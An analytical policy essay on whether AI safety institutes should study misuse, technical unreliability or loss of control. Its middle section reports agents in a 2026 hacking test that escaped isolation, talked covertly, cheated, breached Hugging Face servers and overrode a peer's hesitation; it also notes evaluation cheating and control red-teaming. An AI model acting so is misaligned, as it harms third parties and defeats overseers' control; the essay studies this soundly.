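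Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, combined these two databases with a third and removed duplicates and reports without actual harm, leaving 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026. Two AI models sorted them by type of risk, and the researchers checked a sample against a human's judgement. They selected 1,901 incidents involving companies that file reports with the US securities regulator, to see whether those companies had warned their investors.

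| Type of risk | All 9,001 incidents | The 1,901 linked to companies' filings |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious actors and misuse | 43% | 8% |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 13% | 30% |

People could quote the first column to argue that institutes should concentrate on criminals, or the second to argue that they should study faults. The columns differ mainly because records of misuse often don't identify the company whose AI the culprit used. Neither column divides incidents by intent. The 13% leaves out many technical failures because they are counted under other categories, such as misinformation when a chatbot invents a fact or discrimination when a scanner is biased.

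A larger problem is that an incident enters these databases only if somebody notices it and a journalist or volunteer writes it up. Let $N_m$ and $N_f$ be the true numbers of misuse cases and technical failures, and $r_m$ and $r_f$ the chances that a case of each kind gets into the database. The ratio that a reader sees is

$$\frac{r_m N_m}{r_f N_f}$$

Taking the 43% and 13% at face value, reported cases of misuse are about 3.3 times as common as reported failures. If misuse is also 3.3 times as likely to make the news, the two are equally common. If it is ten times as likely, failures are about three times as common as misuse. Nobody knows how the reporting rates really compare. A scam with a celebrity's cloned face makes a good story, whereas a wrong dose suggested by software looks like an ordinary medical error. But a driverless car that hits someone nearly always makes the news, and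 many fraud victims keep quiet.

Companies could supply some of the missing cases, but *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that developers have little incentive to share what they learn from their incidents. Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies had themselves reported fewer than 2% of the 1,901 incidents in their filings.

The total also depends on what an editor counts as one incident. If the same model gives wrong answers in 1,000 businesses, a database might record 1,000 incidents, one or none. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* acknowledges this difficulty but argues that a database still gives a reasonable minimum even if it counts some events twice, because so much harm goes unreported. That may be right for the total, but knowing the minimum for each kind of harm is not enough to tell which kind is more common.

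Growth in the counts is hard to interpret for the same reasons. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) cites Stanford University's annual AI Index, which recorded 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. Over those years many more people used AI and many more reporters wrote about it, so the number of incidents per million uses might have gone up or down.

The databases are close to useless for estimating the risk of rare disasters. Even if the chance of a catastrophe were 26% every year, ten years would pass without one about one time in 20, so a decade without a catastrophe cannot confidently rule out a risk of that size. A one-in-a-thousand annual chance of a £1 trillion loss would produce no such loss in 99 decades out of 100. This applies equally to an engineered epidemic and to a faulty model that shuts down a power grid. The databases are good evidence that both deliberate harm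 and technical failure happen regularly, but an institute can't use them to decide how to divide its budget.

### One model in many products

When many businesses build on the same model, their failures are no longer independent. Suppose 1,000 clinics each use their own dosing software, and each program has a 1% chance of a serious fault. About ten clinics will have a faulty program, and their patients can go elsewhere. If all 1,000 use the same program, the expected number of clinics with a faulty program is still ten, but there is a 1% chance that every clinic fails at once and patients have nowhere else to go.

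Testing is also better value when the clinics share a model. If a thorough test costs £50,000, they would spend £50m between them on testing separate programs, but one test of a shared model could protect them all. No single clinic would have much reason to pay for that test, which is a strong reason for a public body to examine general-purpose models.

But a defect in a model need not appear in every product built on it. Li and colleagues found that Opus 4.6 succeeded in 69% of attempts at retail tasks but only 8% at car insurance tasks. Businesses also add their own instructions, tools and checks. Rabanser and colleagues used one such setup for each set of tasks, and warn that agents might have behaved quite differently under another. A fault found in the bare model is worth investigating in the products, but testers would still have to check how many of them have it.

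Public records contain few examples of one model failing across many firms. Allmendinger and colleagues could add only 53 incidents to their 1,901 when they also counted the suppliers of AI models inside other companies' products. Such failures may be rare, or reporters may name the product that went wrong without finding out which model it used. The second explanation is probably at least partly right, because a hospital's patients can't know whose model its software runs on, and often the hospital doesn't know either.

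### What a business can find out by itself

A clinic can test its dosing software, but it may not have enough patients to detect an uncommon fault. If the software gets one dose in 1,000 wrong, a trial with 200 patients has only an 18% chance of revealing the error. The clinic would need about 3,000 patients for a 95% chance. If 1,000 clinics ran such trials, they would see about 200 wrong doses in total, enough to establish a pattern. But most clinics would see none, and the rest would probably dismiss theirs as a fluke.

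The clinic's results also go out of date. Allmendinger and colleagues point out that a supplier can change an AI system without notifying the businesses that use it. They found some indirect evidence that these businesses know less about the risks than suppliers do. Companies that had supplied the AI involved in an incident had warned investors about that type of risk beforehand in 58% of cases, compared with 24% for companies that had only used somebody else's AI. But a company's filing reflects what its lawyers thought investors would care about, and a supermarket may understand its chatbot's faults and still consider them too trivial to mention.

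Better methods of measuring reliability would help businesses of every size. In *New Paper*, a blog post about their study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that the AI industry had no good tools for measuring reliability, nor even a good definition of it. They propose metrics intended to supply both, and suggest that an organisation could require minimum scores before it lets an agent work unsupervised. A bank could run such tests without help from an institute, so the premise that businesses can't find defects alone is too strong. They can find common defects, but they have too few cases to find rare ones and can't see what has gone wrong for the supplier's other customers.

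The supplier is better informed, and it does pay attention to faults that cost it money. In 2016–19, companies never disclosed the type of risk involved in 61% of incidents in which a system failed, made errors or came under attack. By 2024–26, that share had fallen to 19%. Companies overlooked fraud and scams more often, in 42% of cases over the whole period. Both findings support the view that companies have more reason to deal with their own faulty products than with criminals. But for 245 of the 383 disclosed incidents in the category of AI system safety, companies warned only of harm to themselves.

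### Safeguards that work most of the time

In April 2026, hackers took over Instagram accounts by persuading Meta's AI support assistant, which could help customers recover their accounts, to link the accounts to the hackers' own email addresses. According to Allmendinger and colleagues, the hijacked accounts included those of the cosmetics retailer Sephora and the Obama White House. The attack was deliberate, but it depended on the assistant's failure to reliably check whom it was talking to.

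Inconsistency is especially useful to an attacker, who can keep trying. If a safeguard refuses a dangerous request 99% of the time, and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts gets through is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$$

Raising the refusal rate to 99.9% cuts this chance to about 10%. For an ordinary user who asks once out of curiosity, the same improvement only reduces the chance from 1% to 0.1%. Someone who wants to stop criminals therefore has good reason to care how consistently a model behaves. Researchers at Princeton University similarly wrote, in response to a request for information on agent security, that agents behave inconsistently and fail when their input changes slightly, even when nobody is attacking them.

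This premise does not justify the broad scope by itself, because safeguards and hijacked accounts already fall within the narrow scope. It does show that an institute concerned only with deliberate harm still needs to measure some kinds of reliability, which could make it easier to study accidents as well. Greater reliability does not always help defenders, since it would also have helped the hackers who used Claude Code.

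### The aeroplane and its inspector

The Center for AI Policy compares focusing only on misuse to checking the pilot and ignoring the aeroplane. This is a strong answer to the view that only misuse matters, because even a trustworthy pilot can do little if a wing fails.

The aviation analogy is less persuasive as an argument about institutes, because aviation often assigns technical failure and deliberate harm to different bodies. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft and the Transportation Security Administration screens passengers, and nobody faults the latter for not inspecting aircraft. The analogy shows that someone has to check for technical failure, but not which body should do it.

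This reply holds only if another body can check for technical failure. American airport security doesn't have to inspect aircraft wings because another agency has the engineers, legal powers and access to do it. Britain has no equivalent body that can examine a general-purpose model before its release, so a government that accepts the Center's point has to create one or give the work to an institute that already has some access. The best argument for the second option is that it is quicker and cheaper.

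The institute's main advantage here is early access, because secret knowledge is little help in testing how models handle refunds and hotel bookings. A few university researchers carried out the 15-model study, with some free computing from OpenAI and Google. But they tested models already on sale, and Anthropic released another too late for them to include in their results. An institute that found the same faults a month before release could give the developer time to fix them.

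The Princeton researchers' experience also shows that the measurements need work. Four outside readers spotted an error in their first version that gave a consistency score of zero to any task on which an agent's results varied at all. The researchers also discovered that agents could find the answers to some of the test questions, in one case by opening a file that contained them. In a response to NIST about benchmarks, researchers at Princeton University argued that current tests measure capability almost exclusively, although NIST's own framework treats reliability as fundamental. An institute with expertise in evaluation could help fix these problems without inspecting hospitals.

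An institute without legal powers can still influence companies by publishing what it finds. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research showing that injuries in American mines fell after operators had to disclose their safety records in financial filings. They also cite research showing that AI companies narrowed the gaps in their systems' error rates after an independent audit made those gaps public. However, the mine operators were legally required to disclose, and Cruise's recall followed outside pressure. Allmendinger and colleagues have more confidence in authorities that can impose fines, and they note that AI safety institutes cannot.

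### The AI Now and Ada Lovelace institutes

The research organisations that criticised the British renaming did not all want the same thing. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute in New York, responded mainly to the British institute's partnership with defence scientists. She welcomed the possibility that it would investigate the dangers of using frontier AI for defence, including weaknesses that let an enemy extract sensitive data from a model. But she feared that such systems would be declared safe before they were ready, on the basis of superficial tests done in the name of security. She wanted independent evaluations that met the standards of safety-critical engineering and were kept separate from partnerships with industry.

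Khlaaf cared more about how rigorous and independent the tests were than about how broad the institute's scope was. She did not mention everyday unreliability, and an institute with the security scope could do nearly everything she asked. Her point about independence has some force in Britain, because the government announced the institute's new name together with an agreement to explore using Anthropic's AI in public services. A government that has just bought an AI system has good reason to want to know how often it fails, but it may also be reluctant to hear, and more reluctant to publish, that the system is unreliable.

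The Ada Lovelace Institute objected mainly to the exclusion of bias. In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Michael Birtwistle pointed to scandals over biased AI in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and warned that inaction could turn the public against the technology. He also told Meyer that it was unclear whether the government still had a plan for such harms. Kyle later partly answered this in his letter, which mentioned grants for new ideas, but funding new ideas is not the same as checking the systems already in use.

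Birtwistle's argument applies to more than technical failure, because some biased systems do exactly what their owners wanted, and investigating malfunctions would not catch them. Anyone who agrees with him about bias should therefore ask institutes to cover more than technical failure. Readers can still accept the case for testing faulty products even if they disagree with him about bias.

### Whether a model-testing body can see the failures

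Whether an AI system's behaviour counts as a failure often depends on what somebody is using it for. Rabanser and colleagues, who include the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, give the example of consistency. A program that writes software should do the same thing every time, but a brainstorming tool that always offers the same ideas is useless. They also distinguish between agents whose work a person checks and agents that act alone. An error rate that is only annoying in the first case may be unacceptable in the second. An institute that sees only the model doesn't know what the product is for or who checks its work.

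Testers' lack of context is a good reason for institutes not to certify models as reliable in general, but a weaker reason for them to avoid technical failure altogether. Hospitals, banks and airlines will all be concerned if a model tends to change its answer when someone rephrases the question. A central tester can measure that tendency and tell their regulators, who can then decide how much it matters for a particular use. Testers also lack context when they study misuse, so the institutes consult experts on poisons. They could consult pharmacists about doses in the same way when they study technical failure.

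The objection does rule out some cheap ways of testing reliability. Rabanser and colleagues found moderate gains in reliability on the airline tasks and almost none on the general research tasks. An institute that tested in only one setting could easily give a hospital false confidence, so it would need to test in several settings and, for the most serious uses, on realistic copies of the products. Both cost money that it could otherwise spend on studying threats from hackers and weapons.

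### Where the mandate would stop

Both "unreliability" and misuse are too broad for any institute to study in full. Unreliability could cover every wrong answer a chatbot gives, and misuse includes using chatbots to fake sick notes or cheat in exams. Institutes leave out that kind of misuse because it is minor, and they could apply the same standard to accidents.

A workable rule might limit the institute to faults in models that many products share, and only where the fault could do grave harm before anyone noticed. A model that confuses dosing instructions in hundreds of hospitals would meet both conditions. The retailer's bad Christmas forecasts would not qualify, since the harm is only commercial. The rejected tenants' case might not qualify either. If the mistake came from the way the letting agents' own supplier matched names, it would be a fault in one product, and a housing or data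 protection regulator would have to deal with it. Even an institute with the broad scope would therefore leave many cases of harm from bad software to other bodies.

Engineers in other fields have made such limits precise. Rabanser and colleagues cite the Federal Aviation Administration's target of no more than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. AI has no comparable target, partly because there is no agreed equivalent of an hour of flight for a model that both drafts emails and handles insurance claims. Until there is one, officials will have to judge which failures are serious enough, as they already do with crime.

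### Whether it would invite political attack

If an institute had announced in early 2025 that it would look for everything that could go wrong with AI, it would have been easy to attack. Axios (2025) reported that Vance told the Paris summit that the future of AI would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety".

Reliability can also appeal to people who want more AI. In *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions*, a statement for the think tank Center for Data Innovation, Bhatti complained that the renamed institute was concentrating on a narrow set of risks. She would have preferred an "AI Solutions Institute" that collected the best ways of using AI. Such a body would soon have to find out which systems worked, though she did not ask for tests of faulty models. Reliability tests would be harder to attack than a programme on bias or free speech, because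 a minister could present them as help for businesses deciding what to buy.

The attacks would more likely come from the companies whose products did badly. A finding that a chatbot can help make nerve gas is alarming, but the developer can add a safeguard and thank the institute. A published table showing that one company's agent gives wrong refunds twice as often as its rival's could drive customers away from that company. Developers give the British institute access voluntarily, so if it published such tables, it might lose early access to the next model and the chance to test whether that model can help make weapons.

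## AI agents that cause harm without a human intending it

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, without any person telling them to. People who argue about an institute's scope usually assume that an attack like this has a human attacker. A human who did the same thing would have committed a crime. The break-in looked like deliberate harm to Hugging Face, but OpenAI, which was running the agents, saw it as a test that had gone badly wrong.

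### The incidents of 2026

OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack. Each agent had to break into practice software and retrieve an answer hidden inside it. To see the most the models could do, OpenAI left off some of the safeguards that its customers' versions have. It also meant to keep the agents away from the internet and from one another.

The agents got around both restrictions and looked for the answers elsewhere. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained a limited amount of private data. They also took over part of OpenAI's own research network and an application belonging to a customer of Modal, another AI company. OpenAI said its customers' data was unaffected.

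About 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). METR (2026), a research organisation that investigated the agents' behaviour with Redwood Research, found that roughly 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been in contact on an improvised message board.

Most of the agents already had the right answer, which they had found by cheating. But some had read the published description of the test, which said that a correct answer counted only if the agent had found it in the intended way, and they told the others. Many therefore kept attacking Hugging Face for days, looking for something that would satisfy the rule. They gained nothing by continuing, because OpenAI's own version of the test didn't have that rule.

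In July that year, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three other organisations during misconfigured tests. In June, an OpenAI agent got into the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the public learned of it only in September.

In December 2025, shortly before these events, AISI reported that none of the models it tested showed harmful spontaneous behaviour, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. AISI had seen early signs of the abilities involved, but only in tightly controlled experiments.

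### Whether a model can be a perpetrator

Some of the agents' written reasoning would look like evidence of deliberate wrongdoing if a person had written it. One agent noted that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and possibly outside the scope of the task, then went back to looking for a solution. Another wrote that it should not harm real systems without permission and paused, but a fellow agent set a six-minute deadline and told it to go ahead.

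Calling the model the perpetrator would therefore bring the Hugging Face case within the narrow scope, along with many lesser cases. OpenAI also found an agent that was supposed to recreate a software package but copied the original instead, after it too had questioned whether this was allowed. If an agent is a perpetrator whenever it writes down a doubt and then acts anyway, so is an office agent that notes a rule against refunds and gives one to close a complaint. An institute that dealt only with "deliberate" harm would then have to study a good deal of ordinary misbehaviour.

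Under a stricter standard, harm would count as deliberate only if the agent was trying to cause it. The Hugging Face agents would probably not meet that standard, because the damage was a by-product of what they were trying to do. In its first account of the incident, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said that all the evidence suggested they were "hyperfocused" on solving the test. The stricter standard therefore leaves out the case that prompted the question, while the looser one covers far too much for a narrow scope.

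Calling a model a perpetrator also gives the authorities few useful options, because they cannot arrest it and a prison sentence would not deter the next model. After the incident, OpenAI withdrew the model mainly responsible and changed how it trains and monitors others, much as a manufacturer might recall a faulty product and correct the design.

The case against the developer is stronger, because people at OpenAI had several chances to stop this. In late May, an internal team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June and the staff on call decided the test did not need to stop. OpenAI says the leaders who handled a related failure in early July did not know about the message board or understand what it meant.

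This may be negligence. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that 15 US state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI demanding more details, and that Alabama's issued a subpoena. But nobody has suggested that OpenAI wanted its agents to attack Hugging Face, so a scope limited to deliberate harm excludes the case unless recklessness counts. If it did, an institute would have to find out what a few employees understood on 27 June. Unlike a state attorney general, a testing body that relies on a company's goodwill cannot demand the emails.

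An agent can cause harm while doing just what it was told if the test it is given contains a mistake. Suppose a contractor sets up a hacking test against an imaginary company and accidentally connects it to the internet. The agent finds a real company with the same name and breaks in. Only the broad scope clearly covers this case. The narrow scope excludes it because the contractor was careless but meant no harm. The security scope, which adds loss of control to deliberate harm, doesn't fit it well because the staff could have switched the agent off at any moment had they known.

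The remaining answer is that there was no perpetrator, which seems right for the Hugging Face attack. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and any institute would have assumed a criminal or a hostile state. Five days later, OpenAI said its own models were responsible. The case would then have fallen outside the remit of an institute limited to deliberate harm, although the damage was the same and the servers still needed repair. With the Medicare portal, uncertainty about who was responsible could have lasted for months.

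An institute concerned only with crime would still have a reason to study the incident, as a preview of what an attacker might do. OpenAI expects other companies' models, including ones that anyone can download, to be able to do the same soon, and criminals will use them. The institute would learn how well the agents could hack, but it would have no reason to ask why they attacked a company that nobody had told them to attack, which is what Hugging Face most needs to know.

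### Loss of control as a kind of attack

On one reading of such incidents, loss of control belongs alongside crime and hostile states, because the harm could be grave and defenders have much the same job. Hugging Face had to detect an intruder, shut it out and work out what it had taken, regardless of whether a person was directing it.

The agents also adapted as an attacker would. In early July, OpenAI repaired the service the agents had been misusing, which wiped out the message board. Within days the agents had found new ways to exchange messages and reach the internet. A fault in software that calculates doses doesn't adapt to a repair in this way. Engineers who want to contain an agent like this therefore have to plan for the worst it might do, as they would with a human opponent.

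Research at the AI Security Institute (AISI) partly reflects this reading. In its post on misuse and loss of control, AISI points out that safeguards against human misuse are not designed to withstand an AI that is trying to subvert them. Its control researchers borrow methods from cyber security, with one team playing a hostile AI while another tries to contain it, and a specialist in hospital software could contribute little to this work.

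### Loss of control as ordinary unreliability

On the other reading, an agent that breaks into a company and an agent that books the wrong hotel have the same defect, since neither did what somebody asked. The history of the July incident supports this view more than its ending does, because the trouble did not begin with hacking.

CyberScoop traces the message board that the hackers used in July back to 8 May, when OpenAI gave an agent in training a spreadsheet task that referred to files stored online. The agent had no internet access, which made the task impossible, though OpenAI had not intended that. Instead of reporting the problem, the agent tried to fetch the files through one of its few tools, failed, and left a file of its own behind. Four days later another agent, which was missing a file of protein data, left a note in the same place to ask whether anyone had it. Other agents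 found such notes and added to them, and this became the message board.

OpenAI named four patterns of behaviour that contributed to the attack:

- Agents cheated to get a better score.
- They kept working on tasks that appeared impossible.
- They communicated without permission.
- They took on goals from one another.

A business could run into the first two faults with any agent. They also caused much of the damage. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the hacking test, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident were among those 198. If the agents had reported that they were stuck, most of that discussion would not have taken place. The office agents that Li and colleagues tested made a similar mistake when they had trouble with a tool and carried on as though the step had worked.

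Making agents more reliable would not necessarily make them safer. OpenAI had trained the model mainly responsible for the attack to be persistent and diligent, qualities that most customers would want. Training office agents to keep trying would probably fix some of their failures, but it would also give them more opportunities to do something forbidden.

A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose that an agent tries up to $k$ approaches to a task before giving up. If the task is solvable, each approach works with probability $a$. If the task is impossible, each approach breaks an important rule with probability $b$. Treating the approaches as independent, the chances that the agent finishes a solvable task and that it breaks a rule on an impossible one are

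$$1-(1-a)^k \quad \text{and} \quad 1-(1-b)^k$$

With invented values of 30% for $a$ and 1% for $b$, the results are as follows.

| Approaches the agent will try | Finishes a solvable task | Breaks a rule on an impossible task |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 66% | 3% |
| 10 | 97% | 10% |
| 50 | Over 99.9% | 39% |

The agent becomes far more useful when it tries ten approaches instead of three. Increasing the number from ten to fifty hardly helps with solvable tasks but makes a violation on an impossible one about four times as likely. The real agents' approaches were not independent, and they shared what they learned, which probably made matters worse. OpenAI found that the attack was driven mainly by agents putting in exceptional reasoning effort, and that some tried riskier things as their effort increased.

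If something like this is true, the two problems are not one defect, as the second reading claims, since the same training can reduce one and increase the other. But the second reading is right that they should be studied together. A tester who measured only how often agents finish their work would recommend more persistence, and might not discover the resulting harm until an agent was given an impossible task.

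### Evidence that would separate the two readings

Researchers could test agents by giving them impossible tasks and an easy, permitted way to report that a task is impossible. If nearly all the agents then stopped, the July attack would look like a failure to report being stuck, and better training and task design might prevent most of the danger. If many carried on and broke rules anyway, the case for comparing them to an attacker would be stronger.

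They could also change the defences to see whether the agent's behaviour changes. An ordinary fault should occur about as often wherever the defences are, but an agent that behaves like an attacker will shift its efforts to whatever is left unguarded, as the agents did after OpenAI's repairs in July. A third useful comparison would show whether models that make fewer everyday mistakes also take fewer forbidden actions. The models need to be of similar ability, because a weak model may break into nothing only because it can't.

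Training records could help settle the cause. OpenAI found that complex cheating became more common over one of the training runs behind the model, and that training then rewarded it. The company says only that this may have contributed to the attack. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes a stronger test that METR proposes, in which researchers remove particular parts of the training data and see how the model's behaviour changes. If removing examples of rewarded cheating made a model both more honest about office work and less likely to break into systems, the two problems would have a common cause.

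A result OpenAI has already published favours the second reading. Its tests showed that a model's tendency to attack computer systems could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the standard ChatGPT software and instructions. Ordinary reliability also depends heavily on the set-up. But if one run in 1,000 would otherwise have gone wrong, a hundredfold reduction would still leave about ten incidents in a million runs, and one group of agents can do a lot of damage, as happened in July.

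Outsiders can't do most of this work with a product that is already on sale. METR says investigators need to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. OpenAI gave METR a fuller set of records in mid-August, but only after METR pointed out gaps in the earlier ones. A public institute with good access could reasonably ask for the same things, though it would need the company's agreement.

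For now, the second reading better explains how the July attack began, and the first explains why it was so hard to stop. An institute that wants to prevent another such attack therefore has to study some ordinary failures, particularly cheating and the refusal to give up, but not all of them. Software that miscalculates a dose because it misread a patient's weight isn't working around obstacles to reach a goal, so an institute would learn very little about loss of control from studying that mistake. Even if the second reading is largely right, then, it justifies widening the security scope only part of the way towards the broad one.

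### The letter to the prime minister

On 29 November 2026, AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to Andy Burnham about the loss of human control. The government published their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* the next day. In it, the directors said that current safety techniques have "significant limitations". According to The Straits Times, they added that there is no reliable evidence that these techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems.

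Their main concern was that AI companies increasingly use AI to build their next models. This could lead to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better ones without human involvement. They thought this had come a lot closer in recent months. Signs of it might appear only after it had begun, according to UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*, which relays Politico's account.

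Companies could run into difficulty well before that. According to Inc. Russia, a business publication, the letter warned that AI might produce more code and experiments than people can check. Companies would then have to give the checking to other AI systems, and any errors those systems missed could affect later generations of models. The average OpenAI researcher already directs agents that do nearly six eight-hour days' worth of work every day, up from about half a day's worth at the start of the year. A researcher who spent an entire eight-hour day checking that work would have only about ten minutes for each hour's worth.

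AI agents can cause harm just by being unreliable, even if no criminal is involved and the AI isn't resisting anyone. One model makes a mistake in its code, another fails to spot it, and people gradually lose the ability to correct the result. An institute probably can't assess that danger without finding out how often AI systems make and miss ordinary mistakes, at least when they are doing AI research.

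The directors did not claim to know when or how far progress would speed up. Shortages of computing power and training data might slow it down, as might AI's difficulty in interpreting ambiguous results. Many of the figures came from the companies' own estimates, which outsiders can't easily check, particularly when companies use their most powerful models internally for months before releasing them. The letter is good evidence of what worried AISI's leaders, but weaker evidence of what will happen.

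### Burnham's response

Burnham took up the warning before a committee of MPs on 30 November, calling for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he set out four "guardrails":

- AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers should be open about the risks and quick to report incidents.
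- Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks.
- AI should be a force for good, and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

He wanted the G20 to agree on a "Manchester Compact" on AI when Britain leads the group in 2027. He also set up a cabinet committee on AI, with himself as chair, and offered AISI's expertise to other countries. AISI was to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

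Little of this was binding on developers. Burnham asked the companies to be transparent and offered to have AISI evaluate their models, and Inc. Russia describes the standards AISI was drafting as voluntary. Stuart Harvey, chief executive of a data company, said in ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* that Britain should consider making transparency a condition of operating in the country. An international agreement will also be difficult to reach without the United States, whose president has dismissed the need for such guardrails, as WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* noted. Anthropic was acting voluntarily when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on the day Burnham spoke that it would delay the next stage of work on its latest model by six weeks to strengthen the model's safety.

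The government's cyber security plans still relied partly on the idea of an attack. The bill before Parliament would require essential services such as hospitals and water companies to report serious attacks within 24 hours. If an agent broke into a water company with nobody directing it, it might be unclear whether that counted as an attack. A parliamentary committee had already asked ministers, in a letter published by UK Parliament, what the Hugging Face incident meant for Britain's AI safety rules and whether the reporting requirements were adequate.

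The British government was by then clearly working to a security scope. The letter would have been outside the remit of an institute limited to harm with a perpetrator, because the letter's main subject was a danger that needs no perpetrator. A prime minister who wanted such an institute is unlikely to have based his policy on the letter. Only the last of his four guardrails mentions bad actors. He was also dealing with the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, and he treated crime and loss of control as parts of the same job. Narayan had done much the same in October, when he warned that "failures or malicious use" of more autonomous systems could have far more serious consequences, according to WAM (2026), the Emirates news agency.

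Read literally, Burnham's first guardrail goes further than the security scope, because a hospital whose software gives it the wrong dose also has an AI that isn't doing what people want. But his plans were narrower. The standards AISI was drafting covered monitoring of the most advanced models, openness about automated research, and risk management by the companies that build those models, so a supplier of dosing software could ignore them.

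## How the scope changes what an institute measures

Testing for misuse checks whether a determined person could ever get a dangerous result from a model, while testing for reliability measures how often an ordinary user gets a wrong one. The same model can do badly on both tests, because it can be capable enough to help a criminal and still be too unreliable to use in a hospital.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

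AI researchers have a measure for each question. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a task succeeds, and *pass^k* (pronounced "pass hat k") is the chance that all of them do. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and that the attempts are independent, so the result of one has no bearing on the others. Then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k \quad \text{and} \quad \text{pass}^k = p^k$$

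A model that succeeds at a task 70% of the time has a 99.99% chance of succeeding at least once in eight tries (pass@8) and a 5.8% chance of succeeding all eight times (pass^8). The first figure matters for a hacker who needs one success, and the second for a clinic that needs eight correct doses in a row. An institute that saw only pass@8 would be right to warn the security services about the model, and one that saw only pass^8 would be right to tell hospitals not to buy it.

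*τ-bench* (2024), which tests how agents deal with customers of a shop or an airline, introduced pass^k because customer service depends on consistency. Programmers were already using pass@k for code, where automatic checks can pick out the one correct program among several wrong ones. Only some kinds of misuse allow such a check. A hacker finds out at once whether he has got into a network, so he can keep trying. But a novice with eight different recipes for growing a virus may not know which one is right, so pass@8 would exaggerate how much the model helps him.

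Retrying also has to be practical. *AssetOpsBench* (2025), a test of agents that help maintain industrial equipment, uses pass^k partly because repeated attempts are impractical in that work. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) adds that the usual ways of estimating both measures assume that earlier attempts don't affect later ones. An agent that refunds the wrong customer, for example, has already changed the accounts before it tries again.

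Using a model's average success rate in these formulas can give very misleading answers. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on software tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent running GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on the mixed ones, its average would be 50%.

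| | From the 50% average | Task by task, then averaged |
|---|---|---|
| Pass@8 | 99.6% | 67% |
| Pass^8 | 0.4% | 33% |

The average exaggerates both what an attacker gains by retrying and how often a regular user will be disappointed. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) therefore recommends calculating the figure for each task before averaging.

Attempts at a single task may not be independent either. If a tool the agent needs is broken all morning, every attempt that morning will probably fail. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proves that when attempts share a hidden condition, the chance that all of them succeed is at least $p^k$ and may be much higher. It recommends treating a large gap between that chance and $p^k$ as a warning that the attempts were not independent.

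Small samples are another problem. In an example from *AgentWorld* (2026), an agent succeeds in eight of ten trials and gets an estimated pass^8 of only 2.2%. The standard method calculates the share of all possible groups of eight trials that contain no failure, which here is one in 45. *AgentWorld* presents the result as the chance that eight users in a row will have a good experience, which is too confident. If the agent's true success rate is 80%, that chance is 17%. One more success would have raised the estimate to 20%, and two more would have raised it to 100%. The method is right on average, but ten trials are far too few for it. Many researchers don't run even ten. According to *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), they too often report results from a single run, which can't show whether an agent is consistent.

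### How much evidence each claim needs

One genuine success is enough to show that a model has a dangerous capability. Mythos Preview needed to finish the simulated network attack only once in ten attempts to prove that it could. But AISI's staff have to check how an agent got the answer, because in July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all its evaluations of hacking ability.

Showing that failures are rare takes far more work. Suppose a hospital will accept fewer than one wrong dose in 1,000. If the true rate were exactly one in 1,000, the chance of seeing no errors in $n$ independent trials would be $0.999^n$. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is lower, a tester needs a run of correct doses so long that it would have had at most a 5% chance of happening at that rate:

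$$0.999^n \le 0.05 \quad \Rightarrow \quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999} \approx 2{,}995$$

That is about 3,000 trials without a failure. If one dose is wrong, the tester needs about 4,700 trials in total to make the same claim.

The trials must also resemble the cases the hospital will see. Testing the software on the same patient 3,000 times would reveal very little about how well it doses anyone else. In a note for METR (2026), a lead researcher on its task-length work says that testing for 99% success, a laxer standard, would take about 300 highly diverse tasks of each length. A narrower set might miss the kind of task the AI fails at. The answer key must be nearly perfect too. If 2% of its answers were wrong, flawless dosing software would appear to fail 20 times as often as the hospital allows.

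Reassurance about misuse is also hard to give, but for a different reason. If ten attempts at an attack all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 26%, at the same level of confidence. More attempts would lower that figure, but no number of attempts with one method can rule out a better method. AISI found, for example, that its agents could solve harder tasks when it let them use more computing power. So a tester who finds no dangerous capability has to convince people that she tried hard enough, whereas a reliability tester has to convince them that she tried enough ordinary cases.

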